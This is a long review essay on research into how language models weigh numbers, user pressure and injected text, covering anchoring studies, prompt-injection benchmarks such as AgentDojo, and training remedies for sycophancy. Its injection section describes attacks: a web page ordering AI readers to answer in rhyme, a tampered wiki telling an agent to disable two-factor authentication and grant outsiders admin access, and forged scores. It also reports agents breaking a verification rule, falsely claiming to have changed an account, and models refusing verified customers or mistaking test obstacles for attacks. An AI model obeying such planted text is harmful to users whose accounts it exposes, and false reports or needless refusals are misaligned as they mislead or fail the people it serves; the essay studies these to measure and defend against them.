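*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) varied how much the model knew. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120b's median anchoring index was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, such as fictional commodities, it was 0.90 to 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. For people, the index is about 0.49. Telling the model that it was in a study of anchoring bias didn't lower its index.

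Both extremes match the formula for the best weight, as long as the number carries some information. Bose similarly notes that relying on the only available signal may be rational. The human middle ground, where people with partial knowledge give the anchor partial weight, seems to be missing. Bose didn't include questions that a model half knows, which are needed to test for this middle ground.

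The formula also helps interpret a finding by Owusu and Feldman (2026), who gave Llama and Qwen models irrelevant numbers. The less confident a model was, the more the numbers moved it, whether or not its answer was right. A sensible estimator would respond this way to a number from an informed source. But an irrelevant number should get zero weight at every level of confidence, so the effect here is still a bias. The models seem to have treated irrelevant numbers as weak evidence.

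If anchoring in models came from stopping too early, more reasoning should reduce it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that additional reasoning made no difference in seven models. Having the models first restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring slightly on all five questions, but the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The reasoning models in SynAnchors did better than most, but this is weaker evidence about reasoning because they also differ from the others in size and training.

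Researchers' choices about how to present the number can matter as much as the choice of model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists 2,430 ways to run one anchoring test on nine models, and some of those choices change the right answer. A number can appear in a comparison question, within the text or only incidentally, and it doesn't deserve the same weight in each case. A study's description of a number as "irrelevant" also needs checking. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) uses the word for anchors of 15°F and 85°F in a question about the highest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, though both look like possible answers.

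### Prices and scores

In practical uses the number is usually someone's opinion. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) gave Claude and ChatGPT a suggested price for a product in the prompt. The largest effect came after the follow-up question "Are you sure?", when Claude often dropped its own recommendation and adopted the suggested price, even an implausible one. The question added no information about what the product was worth, so this switch is much harder to justify than giving the suggestion some weight at the start.

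In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) ran 192,000 evaluations and found that including an earlier score in the prompt pulled a judge model's rating of other models' work toward that score. If the earlier score came from a competent judge of the same text, it is evidence, and moving toward it could make the new rating more accurate. The harm comes when someone later treats the two ratings as independent. Suppose the first judge gives a 6, and the second, which would have given an 8 on its own, gives a 7 after seeing the 6. The average is then 6.5 instead of 7, because the first judge's opinion has three-quarters of the weight. If the writer revised the text between the two ratings, the earlier score describes a different draft and deserves less weight.

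## Injected text: information and instructions

A price or an earlier score in a prompt can matter only as evidence. A prompt injection contains an attacker's instructions, so the evaluator has to consider who is entitled to instruct the model as well as what the model should believe.

Suppose a user asks a model to look up the length of the Danube, and the model opens a web page. The page could affect the reply in three ways:

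| Text on the page | Effect on the reply | What determines whether the effect is proper |
|---|---|---|
| The length, given as 2,850 km | The model corrects a half-remembered 1,900 km | How reliable the page is |
| The length, given as 1,900 km | The model gives a false length | How reliable the page appeared to be |
| A request that AI readers answer in rhyme | The reply rhymes | Whether the page may give the model orders |

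The first two effects are questions of evidence, as with the false documents discussed earlier, but no likelihood ratio can justify the rhyme. If the world's leading hydrologist wrote the page, its figure should outweigh almost anyone else's, and the reply still shouldn't rhyme, because the user didn't ask for verse. The user's authority to ask for it doesn't depend on knowing anything about rivers.

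If a page orders AI readers to answer "1,900 km", a model that gives this answer may have obeyed the order or believed the figure. A command like the one about rhyme avoids this ambiguity because a rhyming reply doesn't suggest a change of belief. Honest reference pages seldom give orders to AI systems, so a model that notices such an order has reason to trust the page's other figures less.

### What developers ask of their models

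OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models and then those from users. Quoted text, attached files and the output of tools such as web search have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

A developer or user can give such text some authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop gives its assistant a customer's communication preferences and tells it to use them for style only. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each reply and free shipping on request. OpenAI wants the assistant to include the thank-you and refuse the free shipping. It lists both a reply that grants the shipping and one that leaves out the thank-you as wrong, so a model that ignored the preferences would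 also fail.

People often delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually expects it to follow the project's README file. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. In other cases it should make its best guess and state its assumption. An instruction file in the project folder deserves more trust than a stray file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

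Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and their users. It should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs "as information rather than as commands that must be heeded". If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but it should consider that the email contains them when working out what the user wants. The constitution treats reliability separately. Claude may trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Even when a tool's output is almost certainly true, Claude doesn't have to follow instructions in it.

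The source of an instruction is usually better evidence of whether it is genuine than its wording. An attacker chooses the words and can make a fake order sound as official as a real one, so an official tone is about equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio near 1). Attackers usually have much less control over whether their text reaches the model as a user's message or as a search result.

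### Scoring an agent under attack

Debenedetti and colleagues built the best-known benchmark for this problem, *AgentDojo* (2024). It gives a model simulated tools for office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, it has over 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's task, and the attacker's text sits where outside text would normally appear, for example in the body of an email. Software then inspects the result, such as whether money moved, so no judge has to interpret the model's reply. There are three main measures:

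- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success is the share of attacked cases in which it does what the attacker wanted.

The original 2024 results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, show why one measure isn't enough:

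| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 48% |

Command-R+ had the lowest attack success rate of the three models, but it completed only a quarter of its tasks even when it wasn't under attack. A model that ignored all retrieved text would have an attack success rate of zero, but it couldn't summarise an email or pay a bill from an invoice. Measuring only attack success therefore rewards a model for ignoring context, which was also the flaw in the sycophancy tests where the user was always wrong.

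An attack score can also be low because the agent lacks the skill to do the attacker's task. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent that task as an ordinary request from the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that the software can also record a failed attack when the agent did what the attacker wanted, because the agent sometimes makes the intended tool call before it has the data the attacker was after.

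Defences need the same two-sided scoring. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed attacks:

| Guard | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 32 | 16 of 64 |
| "System 1" | 13 of 32 | 4 of 64 |
| "System 2" | 22 of 32 | 2 of 64 |

The difference between two and four successful attacks could easily be chance, so attack success barely distinguishes the guards. They differ more clearly in how much they disrupt ordinary work, since the first guard lost ten tasks and the second lost one. A third guard, which used fixed text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard.

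Zverev and colleagues test the line between instructions and data more directly. As *ASIDE* (2025) describes their method, they take 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data, and add an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to either the instruction or the data. A model gets a high separation score if it carries out the probe in the instruction but ignores it in the data, so a model that ignored every probe would not score well. Because the probe's text is the same in both positions, only its place in the prompt can explain the difference. But the test assumes that a model should never act on an instruction in the data, and OpenAI's thank-you example is a case where it should.

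### Results for 2026 models

Fixed attacks rarely work on the strongest current models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agentic safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

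OpenAI published a safety report on its October models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to Bao Yilong, in *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%. Sol's failure rate of 2.87% doesn't show that it is worse than Opus 5, because the tests differ and an attacker with 15 attempts should succeed more often than one with a single attempt. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* found similar mismatches in the results reported for the spring 2026 models. Anthropic reported attack success for four kinds of agent, with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for one kind and Google published no injection results.

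Tests that run the same attacks on several developers' models are more useful for comparison. In a Gray Swan competition cited in *Bounded Agents*, attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Every model complied, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Attacks that adapt to the target succeed more often than fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of fixed attacks without any defence. The PIGuard filter lowered the success rate of these fixed attacks to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the model completed when it wasn't under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter in place.

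Averages can hide large differences between kinds of attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.8%. The results for two of the scenarios, from a larger follow-up with 60 attempts per model, were quite different:

| Model | Revealed a secret | Accepted a false claim of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 0% |
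| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 78% |

In one case from the second scenario, Gemini accepted a forged update to a reviewer's score that appeared in a reply from the paper's author. The update was more a false fact than a command. Gemini mistakenly trusted an interested party to report someone else's score, and a better rule about obeying orders might not have prevented that. If an evaluation counts such cases together with those in which a model obeys a command, the total doesn't show which fault needs fixing.

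A model can also avoid harm without noticing an attack. *AgentCanary* (2026) scores safety and attack recognition separately. Under indirect injection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 for avoiding unsafe outcomes but below 25 for recognising the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about as safe and scored nearly 50 for recognition. Perhaps Sonnet kept to the user's task, which is a good defence, but the user doesn't learn that someone tampered with a document.

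Models can also be too suspicious. Bao reports that OpenAI found its models sometimes mistook obstacles in a test for prompt injection. A model that makes this mistake in real use could ignore a genuine error message or warning, and attack success rates would not measure that failure.

### Pressure to break a rule

Users have more authority than web pages, but they can't waive every rule. In their second study, Basta and colleagues tested whether pressure from users could make a customer-support agent break a rule. They used the same seven models as in their study of answers. The agent worked for an invented company and could change the email address on an account, send a verification code or pass the request to a human. Its instructions allowed it to change the address only if a system note reported a valid code.

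In each of 30 scenarios, the note reported a valid code, an invalid code or no verification. The user then applied the same pressure in all three cases by claiming authority, citing a source, saying that others agreed, or repeating the request. Other conversations included a neutral request to double-check or no pressure. Refusing a verified user counted as an error, so an agent could not do well by refusing everyone.

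| Model | Made the change with no verification | Made the change after an invalid code | Refused despite a valid code | Falsely reported a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 12.9% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 2.5% | 0% | 50.4% | 20.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama and DeepSeek, which had readily abandoned right answers in the first study, never broke the rule in the 960 conversations each had without valid verification. Repetition had shifted the GPT-6 models' answers more than any other pressure, but it produced no violations in any model.

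Ministral 3B was the main exception. Among the scenarios it handled correctly without pressure, it broke the rule in 36% of unverified conversations when the user claimed authority, and in at most 5% under any other pressure. Ministral 8B broke the rule less often, but it refused half of the verified customers and falsely told another fifth that it had changed the address.

Basta and colleagues conclude that, for the stronger models, giving way on answers did not predict breaking policy. However, five of the seven models never broke the rule, so there was hardly any variation in violations to predict. It is also unclear whether the results differed because one study tested answers and the other tested actions. The agent in the second study had an explicit rule, a note that settled whether the rule allowed the change, and an instruction to treat that note as authoritative, while the model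 in the first had only a user's word against its own answer. Even Ministral 3B, which broke the rule most often, had a d′ of about 3.3 over all its support conversations, compared with at most 0.84 when users disputed its answers.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model a rule and a reliable note for questions of fact, or by leaving an action to its judgement. All 30 scenarios also came from a single template, so the perfect scores may not hold for refunds or medical records.

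### When a document reports a new procedure

A notice that a procedure has changed is a claim of fact, but believing it can have the same effect as obeying a command. Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense form, and the agent reads on the office wiki that forms now go in a different folder. If the notice is true, using the old folder would be a mistake, and the employee presumably wants the form to go where the office now keeps them.

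OpenAI discusses a harder case where the user explicitly tells the assistant to follow updated security procedures on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Because the user has delegated authority to the page, never obeying documents would be too strict a rule, but following every instruction on this page would be disastrous. OpenAI wants the assistant to describe the suspicious steps and ask for confirmation before doing anything.

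The right response depends partly on the stakes. If *p* is the probability that the notice is genuine, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × the harm from following a false notice > the cost of asking.

Suppose the agent believes both notices equally strongly, with *p* at 0.95, and a question takes one minute of the user's time. Moving a misfiled form might take five minutes, so following the folder notice loses an expected 0.25 minutes, and the agent should use the new folder without asking. If giving an outsider access would take 10,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 500 minutes, and the agent should ask.

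But an agent can believe that an action is probably allowed and still lack permission to take it. If a message told the support agent in Basta and colleagues' experiment that the company no longer required verification, the agent might reasonably be 90% sure the message was true. Its instructions would still allow the change only after it received a valid code, and it could pass the request to a human. A bank clerk who hears from a trusted colleague that a rule has been dropped is in much the same position until the manager confirms it.

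Attackers succeed more often when users let documents determine more of what the agent does. In the banking tasks in *AutoDojo*, an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash did what the attacker wanted 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% of the time when the user specified everything. In the open tasks, the agent is supposed to take some direction from what it reads, so an instruction in a document does not by itself show that something is wrong.

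A fair test of these cases would put the same notice on a page the user had told the agent to follow and on a page the agent had come across by itself, and would include both genuine and false notices. It would also need to give the agent credit for asking a sensible question, which a written grading guide can do but a check of whether money moved or a setting changed can't. OpenAI uses such guides in its test of compliance with the Model Spec. That test has 596 short conversations, some of which may include messages from tools.

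## Whether resistance and openness can be trained separately

A developer can make a model stand up to pressure by training it to change its answers less often, but the model may then also reject corrections. It can avoid this only if training also improves its discrimination (d′). Model A, the invented example from earlier, conceded to 80% of users who were right and 20% of those who were wrong. If training only made it more reluctant to concede, lowering the 20% to 5% would also lower the 80% to about 52%.

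### Training in both directions

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to teach both abilities at once. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn they generated several alternative replies, some with prompts to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others with prompts to be receptive or resistant. Every question therefore produced a tree of possible conversations. Each reply *y* received the score

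*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + the sum of *s* over all direct replies to *y*,

where correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. Even a reply that contains only "I disagree" can score well if right answers follow from it.

For persuasion-balanced training, the researchers paired alternative replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. In some pairs, that reply kept a right answer, and in others it accepted a correction. The first kind was more common, so the researchers dropped some of those pairs to get an even mix. For comparison, they also trained models on only the first kind or only the second.

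In half of the test conversations, someone challenged a right answer with a wrong one, and in the other half, someone did the reverse. The table shows how often the model's final answer was right.

| Model | Training | Right answer challenged | Wrong answer challenged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
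| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made both models much worse at accepting corrections, while balanced training improved both columns for the 70B model. If every wrong answer in the third column counts as a concession, balanced training raised that model's d′ from about 0.4 to 1.3. It separated resistance from openness less completely in Mistral 7B, which kept more right answers (53.0%, up from 25.3%) but accepted somewhat fewer corrections (59.2%, down from 65.6%).

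The resist-only result for the 70B model probably exaggerates the harm from training only resistance. Some training runs left the model refusing to answer questions, and its average accuracy before any challenge was 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model. The test conversations also came from the same procedure as the training data. On outside tests, which measure only resistance, balanced training lowered the 70B model's rate of adopting misinformation from 60.8% to 22.7% and removed a 33-point loss of accuracy when the model was asked "Are you sure?"

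Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the trained 8B model decided whether to switch answers. The probabilities it gave its own answer and the rival answer predicted 95.9% of its decisions. Adding four other features, including how confident each speaker sounded, raised this only to 96.4%. The model had apparently learned to pick whichever answer it rated more plausible. This works well on trivia, where plausible answers are often true, but it doesn't protect against plausible falsehoods or require the model to assess anyone's argument.

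### A remedy that rejected corrections

Training a model only to resist mistaken users can look successful until the model is tested with users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares several remedies for sycophancy on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The researchers added a hesitant remark from the user giving the correct answer. One remedy fine-tuned models on synthetic examples of disagreeing with mistaken users, and another used reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer.

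The paper's own method, SMART, explores many chains of reasoning for each question. It then rewards each step for making the correct answer more certain, and also rewards a correct final answer. The table includes results from a separate test in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Mistral: right despite a wrong suggestion | Mistral: accepted a right suggestion | Qwen2.5: right despite a wrong suggestion | Qwen2.5: accepted a right suggestion |
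|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The three fine-tuned models accepted 27.4%, 35.2% (LLaMA 2) and 46.7% of the correct suggestions. Beigi and colleagues call this over-correction. They don't report how often the models accepted correct suggestions before fine-tuning when answering normally, so it's unclear how much fine-tuning lowered the rate. A low rate isn't necessarily wrong either, because a hesitant guess is weak evidence.

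But the fine-tuned models weren't appropriately cautious either. Without any suggestion, Mistral answered 48.4% of the questions in the other test correctly. After fine-tuning, wrong suggestions still lowered its accuracy to 23.8%, and it rejected nearly three-quarters of the right ones. SMART did better than fine-tuning on both tests in all three models, so more resistance didn't have to mean fewer corrections, at least compared with fine-tuning.

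### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Both of these studies mostly tested claims without documents to support them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured responses to pressure and to evidence separately:

- "Unsupported yielding" is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after the user writes, "I think the answer is", names a wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?"
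- "Rational updating" is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after the model sees a reference note supporting the correct answer.

The researchers also tested a version of the note that began with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note". They used four question sets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to label true or false) and AQuA (math problems). The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B.

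Before any training, average yielding ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3 to 73.6% for Llama 3.2. The models corrected 53.7 to 64.1% of their errors after a reference note, but only 40.0 to 55.6% when the user presented the same note as an opinion. Presenting evidence as the user's own view therefore made it less persuasive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the models were simply trying to please the user.

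Ma and colleagues then trained each model to prefer one reply over another, using examples of resisting pressure, examples of updating on notes, or both together. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, with updating measured after a reference note:

| Questions | Pressure training: yielding | Pressure training: updating | Joint training: yielding | Joint training: updating |
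|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training on pressure alone reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but updating worsened in nine of those 12. Training on updating alone improved updating in 13 combinations but increased yielding in seven of those. Training only on the preferred replies, without rejected ones for contrast, produced similar trade-offs.

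In nine of the 16 cases, joint training reduced yielding without reducing updating under either presentation of the note, compared with three cases for training on pressure alone. Ma and colleagues emphasise that the trade-off can persist under joint training, as it did in the other seven cases. Joint training might have done better if the two sets of examples had been balanced, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did, rather than pooled. For Llama 3.1, pooling meant 875 examples of updating and 336 of resisting pressure.

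The count of trade-offs also gives equal weight to small and large losses. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1's updating rose by 0.1 points after a reference note but fell by 3.0 after the "I think" version, which counts as a trade-off. The model first got about 67 of the 120 test questions wrong, so 3.0 points is about two answers.

The largest losses are harder to dismiss, but their meaning is unclear. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so a model that changes a wrong answer always lands on the right one, even if it ignores the note. Before training, Llama 3.1 abandoned 91% of its right answers on EX-FEVER under pressure and corrected 80% of its wrong ones after a note. Its high score for updating may partly have reflected a habit of switching answers. If training reduced that habit, the result would have looked like a loss of rational updating.

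Training Qwen3 to resist pressure instead made it yield more on all four question sets. Ma and colleagues count these as failed training runs, and the results are little evidence for or against a trade-off between resistance and openness.

#### What the two measures leave out

The yielding measure starts from a right answer and adds an opinion without evidence, while the updating measure starts from a wrong answer and adds a true note. Because both the starting answer and the added context differ, a change in the gap between the two measures could come from how models treat evidence or from how firmly they hold right and wrong answers.

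The notes also always supported the correct answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test false or conflicting evidence. A model that believed every note would get a perfect score for rational updating. If training made that model more sceptical of notes in general, its score would fall even if it had become better at rejecting false ones.

### Shared parts inside the models

Ma and colleagues argue that the trade-off occurs because the two behaviours rely on the same parts of a model. They estimated how much each neuron and attention head (a component that carries information between words) affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one when the second message arrived. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most influential neurons, depending on the model, while two random sets of 50 would almost never share even one.

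Random neurons are a weak comparison, though. Both measurements compare a prompt that has a second message with one that doesn't, so neurons that respond to any second message could appear on both lists. Ma and colleagues also found that pressure and evidence changed the models' activations in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). But a high cosine can be uninformative. Lee, who studied how reply length affects caving, withdrew a related measurement of 0.785 because shuffled labels also gave 0.6 to 0.9. Lee's directions came from a different comparison, so this doesn't refute Ma and colleagues' result.

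#### Removing 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they changed the model and measured what happened. They looked for weights, the numbers a model learns in training, whose removal would make it give in to users less. For a single weight *w*, setting it to zero changes the model's loss on a response by approximately

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*,

where the loss ℓ is higher when the model gives the response a lower probability. They averaged this quantity over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. A high average meant that removing the weight should make giving in less likely.

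To limit other damage, they calculated the average size of the change on 512 ordinary examples, half of them factual questions and half general instructions, and protected the 0.005% of weights in each matrix that mattered most for these examples. Of the remaining weights, they set to zero the 1,000 that ranked highest for supporting sycophancy, or about one weight in ten million. None of the examples included a claim from another source or a correct suggestion from a user.

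Removing the targeted weights lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in to users from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with familiar wording, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 other weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. The models could also still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the removal hadn't simply stopped them from using context.

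The removal also made the models respond less to reliable sources, such as experts, textbooks and sources with a stated accuracy of 90%. The table gives the average shift in log-odds toward the claimed answer before and after removal. The models received correct claims after a wrong first answer and wrong claims after a right one.

| Model | Claim | From the user | From a reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
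| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

Shapira and colleagues describe the smaller shifts toward correct claims as a loss of useful updating. Reliable sources did correct fewer errors after the removal, which is a real drawback. But Llama's original shifts toward reliable sources were well above the 3.3 to 3.6 that even a 90% accurate source warrants, and the removal brought them closer to that range.

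More worryingly, Llama became worse at telling sources apart. Before the removal, a wrong claim shifted its log-odds by 0.90 more when it came from a reliable source than when it came from the user. Afterwards, the difference was 0.25. Qwen kept most of its much larger difference, and its shifts toward wrong claims shrank by a larger proportion than its shifts toward correct ones. In Llama, the shifts toward correct claims shrank by the larger proportion. Updating toward correct claims and updating toward wrong ones are therefore connected, but not in a fixed ratio.

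The overlap in weights also suggests that resistance and openness are partly connected. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched those originally selected for sycophancy. By comparison, the overlap was 70% and 85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, and about 1% when they selected weights based on recalling facts.

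#### Steering agreement

Steering is another partly selective remedy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* describes an experiment in which Matthew Buchan presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic. He then steered the model toward disagreement by adding the average difference between its activations when disagreeing and when agreeing. On topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% from a similar starting level.

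That looks like a good trade-off, but it depended on the prompt. With neutral wording, the model rarely agreed with both sides even before steering, and steering at half the strength reduced its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Buchan found that the steering direction overlapped about equally with both kinds of agreement, but the model's activations differed between them, so a more precise tool might separate them. The experiment measured agreement with opening statements and didn't test whether the model would still change its mind when given evidence.

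*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method that can gradually raise or lower sycophancy. It works in both directions because removing sycophancy completely risks making a model reject valid opinions. The method could make a model more or less ready to concede, depending on its users, but it wouldn't by itself help the model tell which users are right.

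### Is the trade-off inherent?

The gains from balanced training, and from joint training in more than half of Ma and colleagues' cases, are evidence against an inherent trade-off between resistance and openness. The two can improve together when training rewards both. These results don't show whether a model can learn to judge evidence well, because the balanced models relied on plausibility and the reference notes were always accurate.

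Model size may be part of the explanation, because smaller models know less and so have less basis for deciding who is right. The largest model given balanced training, with 70 billion parameters, had the best results. But size can't be the full explanation. When Shapira and colleagues gave four frontier models system prompts against sycophancy, the models adopted fewer answers from reliable sources as well as from users, although the prompts mentioned only users. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87, and it was 0.90 in the two open models, where the researchers also tried steering. The evidence-only instruction that Basta and colleagues tested on GPT-6 Luna also reduced concessions to both right and wrong users.

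These correlations show that the reductions went together, but not how large the loss was. The correlation would have been 1 even if every remedy had reduced adoption from sources by only a tenth as much as adoption from users. Half of the claims were also wrong, so some of the lost updates would have been errors. A prompt can also do damage unrelated to either behaviour. One of the two prompts lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 57.0% to 35.9%.

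Short replies probably make the trade-off look worse. Shapira and colleagues' prompts allowed only an option letter. Lee found a link between caving and correcting with short replies, but it faded when models could write up to 1,024 tokens. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* also reports that reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones, as one would want. But in the older models that Beigi and colleagues tested, prompting for step-by-step reasoning often didn't improve resistance to wrong suggestions and sometimes weakened it, while SMART's training helped much more.

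The choice of training target may matter most. BayesSFT trained a small model toward probabilities that didn't depend on opinions, yet the model then moved further toward third parties' views than it had before training. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) points to a related problem in training that teaches models to resist bare assertions and accept claims with reasons. The form of a message doesn't show whether its source is reliable, so a model trained this way has no basis for rejecting an unreliable source that gives reasons. In the paper's experiments, this training destroyed the base model's partial ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

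The proposed remedy is to include the source's reliability *r* in the training data and vary the model's confidence in its own answer, *p*. At the same *r*, the model should then switch answers on some questions but not on others, so it can't succeed by always trusting sources above a certain accuracy. It has to switch only when *r* is higher than *p*, which is also what Bayes' rule requires on a two-option question. The paper reports that preference training can teach a model to switch in this way. In ordinary conversation, the model would also have to estimate *r* from what the user writes.
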